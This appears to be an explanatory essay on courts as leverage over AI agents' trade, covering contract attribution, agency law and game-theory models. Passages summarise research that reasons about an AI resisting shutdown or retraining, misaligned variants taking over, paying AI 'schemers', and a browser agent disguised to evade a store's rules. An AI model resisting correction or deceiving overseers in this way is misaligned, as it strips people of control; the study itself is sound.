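# Court Enforcement as a Control Point over Autonomous AI Economic Activity

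## What does a court add to a trade?

Court enforcement is the use of state power to make someone pay a debt, perform a contract or hand over property. A seller whose customer does not pay can sue, and if the seller wins, officers of the court can take the money from the customer's bank account without the customer's consent. This power is a large part of why strangers give each other credit, pay deposits and sign leases.

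Software now takes part in this kind of business. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts on general instructions, including by making contracts and payments, without approval of each step. Its principal is the person or company it acts for, and the counterparty is the other side of a deal. There could also be ownerless agents, which have no identifiable principal. If either kind of agent needs courts for its important trades, courts are a control point, meaning a place where an institution can grant, refuse or reverse something that an activity depends on. How much leverage this gives people depends on how much of a trade depends on a court, which is easiest to see by following one business.

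### An agent with $100,000

Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind and now head of Microsoft's AI business, proposed a practical test for AI in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI system would be given $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail web platform. Suleyman expected that a human would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers.

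Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, considers a case with less human involvement in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). The agent would have to sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and insurance, hire people, set prices and fill orders. Hadfield asks who is the party to those contracts, and who may sue if someone cheats the business. The legal scholar Noam Kolt starts from the same instruction in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) and asks what it authorises the agent to do, and who is liable when harm follows.

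A shop in San Francisco already comes close to the example. Its owner, the startup Andon Labs, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. But Andon Labs signed the lease itself, as Blooloop's *Andon Market* notes, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company, not Luna, formally employs the two shop workers. The landlord and the workers were therefore relying on promises from a company they could sue.

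Agents have achieved less when running businesses without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test, begun on 30 November 2026, in which three leading models ran 15 online businesses, each with $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, for 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports 12 sales in total and a loss at every business. The trial was very short, so it is probably weak evidence of what agents could do in a year.

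Agent shopping for consumers is growing much faster. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on orders seen by the fraud-screening company Forter, put agent-placed orders between 26 and 30 November 2026 at 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season. These orders averaged $218, against $98 for people buying directly. The growth started from a tiny base, and Forter gives no share of all orders. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts agents at 0.4% of orders and 0.2% of their value. These shares do not fit Forter's order sizes, because orders more than twice as large should make up a larger share of value than of orders. The safest reading is that agents place well under 1% of online orders.

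### From the first order to the first dispute

Suppose the agent decides to sell kitchen scales. Its first steps don't directly require a court or a state register. It studies the market, writes product pages and buys advertising by card. If the adverts do not run, it stops paying.

Buying stock is different because the agent asks for credit. It wants $60,000 worth of scales and proposes to pay the manufacturer $20,000 now and $40,000 in sixty days. For those sixty days, the manufacturer has given up its goods and has only a promise for the remaining $40,000. It does not know the buyer, so the promise is valuable mainly because a court can enforce payment.

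A careful manufacturer will also take a security interest in the scales, which is a right to seize and sell them if the buyer does not pay, and enter it in a public state register. Hadfield points to such registers for machinery, inventory and unpaid invoices. A bank that later considers lending against the same scales can look up who has the first claim on them.

The manufacturer might refuse credit and ask for all the money in advance. Then the agent needs the court instead, because it has paid and holds only a promise of delivery. Whenever payment and delivery happen at different times, the side that goes first bears the risk that the other won't perform.

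Renting a warehouse depends on both a court and a land register. The register shows that the landlord owns the building and has the right to let it. The lease is a contract, and if the rent stops, the landlord will normally need a court order to evict the tenant. If the landlord changes the locks halfway through the lease, the tenant needs a court too. Unlike a bank balance, a warehouse cannot be moved to another country when a dispute begins.

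Selling the scales relies on courts least. Customers pay by card before anything ships, and the platform handles complaints. If a $40 kitchen scale never arrives, the buyer gets a refund from the platform instead of suing. If this happens often, the platform closes the seller's account. Courts matter in two cases. First, the platform may hold the seller's takings. If it refuses to release, say, $80,000, the seller has little recourse beyond a contract claim. Second, the product may infringe a patent, which is an exclusive right to an invention and exists only because a state office granted and recorded it. The patent's owner can ask a court to stop the sales, which may leave the whole stock nearly worthless.

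Before Christmas the agent pays a second supplier $30,000 in advance, and nothing arrives. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent buys market data, the provider does not deliver, and the agent sues. Kolt adds that an agent could not do this in its own name, because AI agents lack legal personhood and standing (the right to bring a particular claim). A legal person is a human or entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and Hadfield traces the idea back to the Roman Republic, where towns could own property and go to court separately from the people who ran them. The agent's principal, or a company the principal owns, therefore has to bring the claim for the $30,000. Kolt mentions that an agent could possibly work around this by hiring a human to act for it through one of the websites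 that already offer this service.

### From claim to seizure

The claimant starts by filing a claim in a court that has jurisdiction, or legal authority, over the supplier. The claim must then be formally delivered to the supplier, a step called service of papers, and a case cannot normally go ahead without it. A company that registers in a state has to give the name and address of someone there who will accept legal papers, so a claimant can serve the company without tracking down its owners.

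If the supplier never answers, the court can usually decide against it by default. Otherwise both sides present their case and the court gives a judgment, its binding decision on who owes what. Many business contracts instead send disputes to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose and whose binding decision is called an award. An arbitrator has no officers and cannot take money from a bank account, so if the loser will not pay, the winner has to ask a court to recognise the award. Recognition is the state's acceptance that the award is legally valid. A judgment from a foreign court generally needs recognition too. States also decide whether to recognise contracts and companies, and a claimant cannot sue on a contract that no state recognises.

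If the supplier still refuses to pay after a judgment, the claimant has to find assets and enforce the judgment against them. A court can order a bank to hand over the supplier's balance, send officers to seize its goods, or allow the debt to be entered in the land records so that the supplier cannot sell its building free of the debt. A claimant who fears that the supplier will hide or spend its money first can ask early on for a freezing order, which forbids the supplier to move assets while the court decides the claim.

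Now suppose instead that the agent never pays the first manufacturer its $40,000. The procedure is the same, but it may fail at the start. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, asks how anyone would find the person who set an agent going months earlier if that person never disclosed a name. Without a name and address, the manufacturer cannot serve anyone with the lawsuit. Hadfield proposes making agents register, as companies do. Legal personhood would make the agent itself a possible defendant, but Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that it would also need assets in its own name that a court could seize.

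### Why most deals never reach a judge

Very few contracts go through any of this, but courts matter to the others too. The supplier that took the $30,000 has a choice to make before anyone files anything, and what a court would do later affects that choice.

As an invented example, suppose that if the buyer sues and collects, the supplier must return the $30,000 and loses another $6,000 in interest and legal costs. Let p be the chance that this happens. Keeping the money pays only if $30,000 is more than p × $36,000, so p must be below about 83%. If word of the default would also cost the supplier $15,000 in future business, keeping the money pays only if p is below about 42%. A court can therefore deter a supplier without being certain, or even very likely, to make it pay, provided the supplier has something else to lose. A supplier that plans to vanish next month has no future business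 to lose, so only a very reliable court would deter it.

The chance p depends heavily on cost. Hadfield argues that when legal rules are more expensive to enforce, people enforce them less often and the rules deter less. Nobody will spend $5,000 on a lawyer to recover $218, the average agent-placed order in Forter's data. For purchases of that size, nearly all enforcement comes from refunds, card disputes and bans, so most of what agents buy today is the kind of trade in which courts matter least. A court adds much more to trades that involve stock on credit, leases or large deposits, which agents have only begun to handle.

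The possibility of a lawsuit also shapes deals in which nobody considers cheating. It affects whether the manufacturer offers sixty days' credit, how large a deposit the landlord wants, and whether the bank lends at all. Hadfield and Koh make this point about companies, which must register to sue and be sued in a state's courts. In their account, both sides need that access to the courts before they will contract. They also note that people keep many bargains informally because they value future dealings, though how far that can replace courts is a separate question.

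### Two powers

In the scale business's dispute over the $30,000 deposit, the agent's side was the claimant and asked a court for help. It was the defendant in the dispute over the $40,000 invoice, and a court acted against it. A state therefore has two powers over an agent's business. It can refuse to help the agent's side collect, and it can compel the agent's side to pay or obey, by seizing assets if necessary. Kolt similarly describes agents as "consumers" of law when they use contracts and courts, and as "subjects" of law when their conduct complies with legal rules or breaks them. The two distinctions match only roughly, because an agent can break a rule, and so be a subject in Kolt's sense, while staying beyond the reach of any court.

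A court can easily refuse to enforce an agent's claim, because a judge can dismiss it without knowing where the agent runs or keeps its money. But refusal hurts only those who need the court's help. An agent that has received $40,000 of scales and does not mean to pay for them has no reason to sue. The court can act against that agent by compelling it to pay, but this is much harder, because somebody has to identify a defendant, serve the papers and find assets that the court's orders can reach.

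A state can hold one of these powers over an agent and lack the other, because the two have such different requirements. If an ownerless agent keeps its money in crypto assets and holds the secret keys itself, a court can easily turn away its claim against a supplier but may have no practical way to collect what the agent owes. Another agent might sell digital downloads, with payment in advance, into an ordinary American bank account. That agent may go for years without needing to sue anyone, so a threat to refuse it help means little, but a single order to its bank could take everything it has.

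Legislators sometimes deliberately separate the power to sue from the capacity to be sued. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many American states follow, a company from elsewhere that does business in a state cannot bring claims in that state's courts until it registers. Other people can still sue it there. Limits on who can use the courts are very old. Hadfield and Koh note that in ancient Athens a man had to be a registered citizen to own land or to have a court enforce his contracts.

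The two powers also affect each other through the terms that counterparties offer. A manufacturer that doubts it could collect from an agent will demand payment before shipping. An agent that has put itself beyond a court's power to compel will therefore tend to pay in advance, and if the supplier then fails to deliver, the agent's side is the one that needs a court.

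## Why would power over enforcement be power over AI agents?

Refusing to hear an agent's claims gives a state leverage only if the refusal hurts the agent or its principal. Suppose the kitchen-scale business, which owes its manufacturer $40,000, keeps its money where no court can reach it. The manufacturer cannot collect, but the state could still refuse to hear the business's claims until it pays. Suppliers could then keep its deposits, and landlords could lock it out, without fear of a lawsuit. An owner who expects to buy stock and rent warehouses for years may prefer to pay the $40,000.

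This threat works only under five conditions:

- The agent or its principal values future trade, and so has something to lose.
- Part of that trade needs courts.
- The substitutes for courts, such as payment in advance or a good reputation, are worse. If they worked equally well, exclusion would cost nothing.
- Courts can identify the agent when it comes back.
- States are willing to exclude it.

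The last condition may not hold. Exclusion rewards anyone who cheats the excluded business, so the supplier that took its $30,000 deposit and delivered nothing could keep the money. It also drives away trade that another country may welcome. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) analyzes this kind of competition in a bargaining model. It proves that if an AI system can buy something it needs from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the system needs the thing. If a dozen countries offered equally good courts, an agent that depended heavily on courts could still depend very little on any one country.

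### A simple model of exclusion

A simple hypothetical model shows how the conditions combine. An agent gains g once through misconduct. With probability p, someone detects the misconduct and the courts permanently exclude the agent. Its business earns y per period, and exclusion removes a share s of that income. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and the business may not last.

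The losses start one period after the misconduct, so their value today is

s·y·(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = s·y·δ/(1 − δ)

and the threat deters the agent if

p·s·y·δ/(1 − δ) > g.

Suppose the business earns $10,000 per period, exclusion would remove 60% of that, the chance of detection is 50%, and δ is 0.95. The expected loss is then 0.5 × $6,000 × 19 = $57,000, which is enough to deter a default on the $40,000 invoice. If the business finds substitutes for courts that are good enough that exclusion would remove only 10% of its income, the expected loss falls to $9,500 and defaulting becomes profitable.

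Patience matters about as much. With 60% of income at stake, the threat deters the $40,000 default only if δ is above about 0.93. If the business has a 50% chance of closing after each period, δ is at most 0.5, so the expected loss is at most $3,000.

The threat is even weaker if the agent can return under a new identity. Let c be the cost of doing so, including a new company, new bank accounts and the time it takes to win back customers. An excluded agent will pay c whenever that is cheaper than staying excluded, so the expected loss cannot exceed p·c. If c is $2,000, exclusion deters only misconduct that gains less than $1,000, however much the business depends on courts. To deter the $40,000 default, a new identity would have to cost more than $80,000. Setting up a company costs far less than that, so exclusion probably has to apply to something an agent cannot replace cheaply, such as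 a human owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes tying agents to companies of their own, whose assets the law could confiscate.

The model covers only the power to refuse. If a court can reach the business's bank account, it can take the $40,000, and the owner's plans for the future hardly matter. Refusal is therefore most useful against agents whose assets a court cannot reach.

### Rights as something to lose

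In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, apply similar reasoning to a much bigger threat, catastrophic conflict between people and AI systems. They ask how law affects the risk of such conflict, assuming that the systems have goals at odds with ours and can anticipate what people will do. They also assume the systems are moderately powerful, meaning they have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a fight.

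Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system can foresee this, and it cannot pursue its goals once switched off, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein give each side two moves: attack the other or ignore it. A human "attack" includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell below.

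| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

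The payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains control of resources the other side would have used, but attacks also destroy resources. Attacking is better than waiting and having to defend, and a war that both sides start destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

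Threatening the AI with a fine or a ban does not help here, because it already expects people to switch it off if they can. The first of the five conditions is not met, since an agent with nothing to lose has no reason to fear exclusion.

In their view, giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would not be enough either. Suppose this right raises the AI's payoff when it obeys humans who exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and leaves the humans with 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000. But the result is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI and the humans would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so no division satisfies both. A promise to respect the right is also hard to believe, because everything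 the right gives the AI is taken from humans, who would always be tempted to take it back.

### Why contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein use a single sale to show how a contract can leave both sides better off. If both sides perform, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so neither side will risk going first. With a court, the seller can sue an unpaying buyer for the price, which leaves each side with 2 after the costs of the lawsuit. Cheating now brings less than performing, so the sale goes ahead.

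Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue. But they could make many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine design, and a court could enforce each one. A side that attacks gives up all later trades. If each trade is worth 3 to a side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, the trades are worth more in total after 1,667 rounds.

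To make use of contracts, AI systems would also need property rights, because otherwise anyone could take what they earned. They would need the right to sue for deliberate harm, which is part of tort law, or people could threaten them instead of trading with them. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about political rights, and note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizens, who mostly cannot vote. They oppose giving AI systems rights to privacy, unsupervised copying or self-improvement. In the exclusion model, privacy would lower the chance of detection and free copying would make new identities easier to create, so both would weaken the leverage.

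Some experts worry that any such rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and that courts have long experience balancing them. Salib and Goldstein also want duties to come with the rights. Once an AI system owns money and depends on contracts, a court can fine it or bar it from some kinds of business, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose the right to practise. They would base penalties on how much a violation helps the system gain power, since the violation may cause no immediate harm.

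### How much weight the game can bear

The figure of 1,667 rounds leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only for very patient players. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor per round. That value exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.95, it is 60. How much patience this requires depends on how often the parties trade. If a round takes a year, almost nobody is patient enough. If they trade every day, a discount factor of about 0.80 per year is enough. Peace in this model therefore depends on a large and frequent flow of trade, which a legal right to trade does not guarantee.

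The game also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, regardless of what it earned before. In practice, a system that trades for 1,000 rounds and then attacks would probably keep some of its earlier gains. Its incentive to attack at any point would then depend on whether the remaining trade is worth more than an attack now, as in the exclusion model. Past cooperation is weak evidence that trade will continue to be worth more.

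Even with patient players, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. If either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting AI systems rights early, while people could still easily dominate them, because a concession that involves sacrifice is a more convincing sign of good intentions than a promise. The argument also depends on people still having something AI systems want to buy, which may not last if AI does most of the work.

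Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human conflicts for a link between trade and peace. One survey of research on trade between nations found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. In a randomised trial, giving Israelis the chance to trade shares in Israeli and Palestinian companies made them more likely to vote for peace. This is some evidence that commerce changes what people are willing to risk, but it is little evidence about AI systems, which may differ from people in what they want and how easily they can be replaced.

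The threat of losing trade seems much better suited to deterring ordinary misconduct than to preventing a takeover. In the game, a successful attack is worth over 1,600 times as much as one round of trade, while the default on the scales is worth less than seven times the $6,000 per period that exclusion would remove. Both sets of numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of a realistic case in which an agent would gain as much, relative to its trade, from not paying an invoice as from controlling the world's resources.

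### Agents that the threat does not move

Few agents would want money for its own sake, but most goals are easier to reach with it. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers. It would still want computing power, so it would have a reason to keep trading. An agent whose only task is to finish a project by Friday is a harder case, because nothing that happens to the business next month affects that task.

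Other systems may not have stable goals. The online essay *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses systems that seek only a high score in training, and systems that pursue different goals in different contexts. It argues that a deal doesn't require fully consistent goals, only that the system behaves better when people offer it something and responds to whether they seem likely to follow through. Whether a particular system does so is an empirical question. The same test would apply to threats, so exclusion doesn't deter an agent if telling the agent about it doesn't change what it does.

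Exclusion can still be useful in that case, because it leaves the agent with less to spend. The business that earned $10,000 per period now earns $4,000, regardless of what its agent thinks. Mohseni models this effect in a population of AI variants, where those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose well-behaved variants leave 10% of resources to people and misaligned ones leave none. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, the penalty has to take at least 20% of the resources of those caught to stop misaligned variants from spreading. If the monitors are drawn from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread, and past a tipping point they take over.

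A different problem arises when an agent can gain more from one seizure than from all later trade. If the scale business holds $200,000 of its customers' money, an expected loss of $57,000 will not stop it from disappearing with the money. Counterparties can reduce this risk themselves by leaving less money with the agent at any one time. A manufacturer that gives $10,000 of credit instead of $40,000 depends much less on the courts, though it also sells fewer scales.

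Mohseni makes the same objection to Salib and Goldstein on a larger scale. Rights to contract and own property support peaceful trade only while the AI gains more from continued trade than from breaking the bargain. In Mohseni's model, people have leverage over an AI system that does not care about them only if it depends on something they supply or they can impose losses on it. Refusing enforcement gives people leverage if the AI depends on enforcement, and seizing its assets imposes a loss. Both the dependence and the loss have to be large relative to what the system can produce. Losing $40,000 would hurt a small shop, but an agent that earns $10 million a month might treat it as a business expense.

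Salib and Goldstein largely concede this point. They say their argument fails for systems so powerful that they could win a conflict with almost no losses or would gain nothing from trade. They also say rights could make things worse, because a moderately powerful system might use its earnings to become that powerful and then attack. They reply that such a system would have tried to take over even without rights. That follows if the prisoner's dilemma describes the starting point correctly. If people could have kept the system under control without giving it rights, the rights would have added to the danger.

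### When the principal pays

Today the income belongs to a principal, who also bears the loss. This strengthens the leverage in some ways. A human owner or an established company usually cares about the coming years, has assets, and cannot easily change identity. The threat can work by making the principal choose and supervise agents more carefully, even if it does not influence the agent at all.

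How much a principal will spend on supervision depends on the same numbers. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance per period of doing something that would expose the business to exclusion, monitoring would cut this to 1%, and the principal gains nothing from the misconduct. If each instance of misconduct carries an expected loss of $57,000, monitoring saves the principal about $2,280 per period, so a sensible principal will pay up to that amount for it. If exclusion would remove only 10% of the income, monitoring is worth $380.

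This works badly when principals cannot control what their agents do. If no available monitoring reduces the 5%, the principal can respond to the threat only by using the agent less or not at all. It also works badly if the principal is a company that has few assets and is easy for its owners to abandon. The owners will compare the penalty with the cost of starting another company, which brings back the problem of cheap new identities. And when the misconduct enriches the principal, as with the unpaid invoice, the principal may not want to prevent it.

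### Promises that people make to AI systems

A bargain also requires the AI system to believe that people will keep their side of it, and under current law it has little reason to. As Salib and Goldstein point out, a person can break a deal with an AI system without penalty. If the person keeps the deal, the system's owner can still take the proceeds and break any promise to share them.

This is a practical problem for researchers who want to pay AI systems to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying schemers, which are AI systems that secretly work against the people who run them, to reveal their misalignment. It suggests that such deals could help prevent later takeover attempts by more dangerous systems. A system strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one may have no better option. According to Transformer's *Making deals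 with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the idea is still far outside mainstream discussion.

Suppose a company opens a bank account for an AI system, pays in the money it promised and hands over the login details. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that the system should doubt what the money is worth unless it spends it at once, because people could still take it away. A law that let AI systems own property might not reassure it. People have an interest in defending each other's property because theirs could be taken next, but they may feel no such concern when someone takes an AI's. The system also has to judge whether the offer is real, even though its developers control much of what it sees and can train false beliefs into it. Finally, the person making the offer may have no authority to keep it, since a technology company, for example, cannot bind a future government.

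Two proposals would partly solve this. The same essay favours quick payments that the system can verify and nobody can reverse. These work better for small, short deals than for a promise to behave well for years. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests making the promise through selected humans, who can sue in their own right if the developer doesn't pay. But the AI system has to trust them to use the money as it wishes, and it cannot sue them if they don't.

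An agent with a principal mostly avoids this difficulty, because the principal can sue when a counterparty breaks a promise. An ownerless agent has no such protection. This also weakens the threat of exclusion, because courts that already turn away all of an agent's claims cannot punish it by refusing to hear more. Before a state could threaten ownerless agents with exclusion, it would have to give them some access to its courts, either directly or through someone who can sue for them.

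## Will courts enforce a contract that an AI agent made?

Courts will usually enforce a contract that an AI agent made if the agent has a principal, the person behind the software. Without one, there is normally no contract. Courts in the United States and many other countries treat a contract made by software much like any other, so the principal is bound by it and can also sue on it. The legal step that ties a machine's action to a person is called attribution. Most of the hard cases are about which person is bound and what that person counts as having known, which are both questions of attribution.

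### Tying a machine's action to a person

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) stops US courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An electronic agent is any automated system that acts without a human reviewing the action at the time. The web-agent company TinyFish points out that the Act contains no test for when an action is attributable.

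Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* gives Ohio's version of section 14, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also contract with a human, such as a customer who clicks "buy" knowing the software will then complete the sale.

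Section 14 allows a contract to be formed even if no human reviewed the deal, but it doesn't settle who is bound. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments extend this to the acts of the person's electronic agent. The comments compare an electronic agent to a tool, whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that AI might let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

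The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted a more explicit rule in Article 7 of its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what a system does. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Nobody can escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. If the kitchen-scale business's agent orders $60,000 worth of stock, the owner of the business is the buyer, and the companies that trained and host the model are not parties to the contract.

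The commission adopted the Model Law in July 2024, and the UN Information Service (2024) described it as covering AI, smart contracts and deals between machines. It is a template, so it has no force until a country enacts it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* explains that, because enactment will take time, the commission and the European Law Institute are drafting standard clauses that businesses could use in the meantime. Companies could put them in a framework contract or in the terms of an online marketplace. For example, a supplier and a shop owner might agree that orders signed with a certain digital key bind the owner, but orders above $100,000 need a human's confirmation.

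### A price 250 times too high

The ordinary defences to a contract, including fraud and mistake, still apply after attribution. Mistake is particularly hard to apply to software, because the defence often depends on what the other side knew.

The leading case is Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed its own orders on it, through a program that took its prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that traded on the exchange without human involvement. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had written most of that program.

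On 19 April 2017 Quoine's program stopped placing orders because Quoine had failed to make some necessary changes to its systems. This left the exchange with almost no open orders. Boonen had designed B2C2's program to respond to a shortage of market prices by offering to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. The thin market also made it look as if some customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. Quoine's software automatically bought ether to close their positions at the best price it could find, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin.

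Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, although its own terms made completed trades irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine replied that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release one side from a contract if it was mistaken about a term and the other side knew of the mistake. Quoine argued that the customers had assumed they would trade near the market price, and that nobody would knowingly have paid 10 bitcoin.

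But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore treated the program as carrying out Boonen's decisions, and asked what he knew at any time between writing it and the trades. They accepted that he had set the price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short, and that he had not foreseen that someone would pay 10 bitcoin only by mistake or set the price to exploit that. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of their contracts. By four to one, the judges held Quoine liable for breach of contract and left the damages for later. They rejected a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

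The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

The majority's reasoning fits modern agents poorly. Suppose a manufacturer's pricing software lists $30 scales at 12 cents, also an error by a factor of 250, and a shop's agent orders 2,000 of them for $240 instead of $60,000. Nobody wrote a rule for this situation. The shop's owner only told the agent to buy stock cheaply, and the engineers who trained the model have never heard of the manufacturer. The agent might not place the same order twice, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A court that looked for a programmer's knowledge would find none, and the purchase would probably stand. Yet the agent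 might have written in its log that the price was obviously an error and that the order should go in before anyone corrected it.

Letting that purchase stand would reward owners for knowing as little as possible about what their agents do. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* offers a better test. If one side could not reasonably have expected what its system did, and the other side knew or should have known this, the other side cannot rely on the action. The manufacturer would probably win, since any buyer should realise that 12 cents is a mistake. This test is close to Mance's approach, and a court can apply it without deciding what a language model knows.

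### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Lawyers can also deal with the log by comparing the AI to a human agent. When a company acts through a human agent, such as a purchasing manager, the law generally treats the company as knowing what the manager knows about the job. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the owner of the scale business would count as knowing that the price was a mistake.

In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), Deborah DeMott argues that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. DeMott was the sole Reporter, or lead drafter, of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American agency law. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Software is not a person and has no assets. In DeMott's view, an AI agent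 is an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and how independently it works makes no legal difference. Mik's review of the article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), largely agrees.

The choice between these views matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions. For example, the owner might set a limit of $60,000 and the buyer might order scales for $600,000. A human manager's order would bind the owner only if the owner's own words or conduct gave the supplier good reason to think the manager could place it. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Without it, the supplier can usually sue the manager personally for claiming a power he did not have.

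If courts apply the rules for human agents to an AI agent that exceeds its authority, the supplier could be left with nobody to sue, because the AI agent has nothing to pay with. If courts instead treat the AI agent as the owner's instrument, the owner is bound by the contract, much as if the owner had typed an extra zero in an order. The owner then has only the ordinary defences, such as a mistake that the supplier should have noticed.

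DeMott would still apply apparent authority when a company presents software to the public as able to act for it. Mik doubts that this is necessary, because the user of a tool is liable anyway. It also may not work, because a customer who sees one website doesn't picture a principal and a separate agent. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal likewise treated a chatbot as part of the airline's website. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the tribunal made the airline pay.

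DeMott and Mik also do not fully agree on whether the law should attribute software's knowledge to its users. DeMott suggests that doing so could simplify lawsuits, but warns that users could then count as knowing everything their systems had processed. An agent may read thousands of supplier documents that its owner never sees. Mik objects that the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and that what a neural network "knows" is hard to extract from its internal numbers. This objection is weaker for an agent's written log, which a court can read like any other document.

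Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject applying agency law directly. They use it as a list of what can go wrong when one party acts for another, then look for ways to prevent those problems in software. One way is an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request only certain actions. A bank's API could refuse any payment above $60,000, for example. Another is training that makes models decline harmful requests. Desai and Riedl want this training to include the duties of loyalty that human agents owe, which they find missing from current computer science. They also want agents to explain what they are doing so that users can stop or reverse it.

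Desai and Riedl are fairly relaxed about the errors that remain. They cite a newspaper columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and the head of a $1.8 billion company who honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted. Others are more worried. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom they criticise, would treat AI agents as risky agents that nobody manages. Kolt argues that new rules are needed because agents exercise discretion and their loyalty is in doubt.

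Software limits seem worthwhile, but they can't replace attribution. Someone still has to pay for an order that gets past them. An interface also restrains only the agents that use it, and many agents now shop through ordinary websites. DeMott's view is the most useful of these for preserving the leverage of courts, because it gives a supplier somebody to sue whenever the supplier can find the user. But it makes even careful users liable when their agents act unexpectedly, which will seem harsh if the user is a consumer.

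### The user or the maker?

Treating an agent as a tool makes its user responsible for what it does. But a court that wants to stop an agent would often prefer to act against its maker, who may control millions of copies. Amazon sued one such maker, Perplexity, whose Comet web browser includes an agent called the Assistant that logs in to a customer's Amazon account and shops there.

In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's Comet agent was disguised as Google's Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had refused to follow the store's rules, which require agents to act openly. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had refused permission before Comet's release, and Perplexity had declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet.

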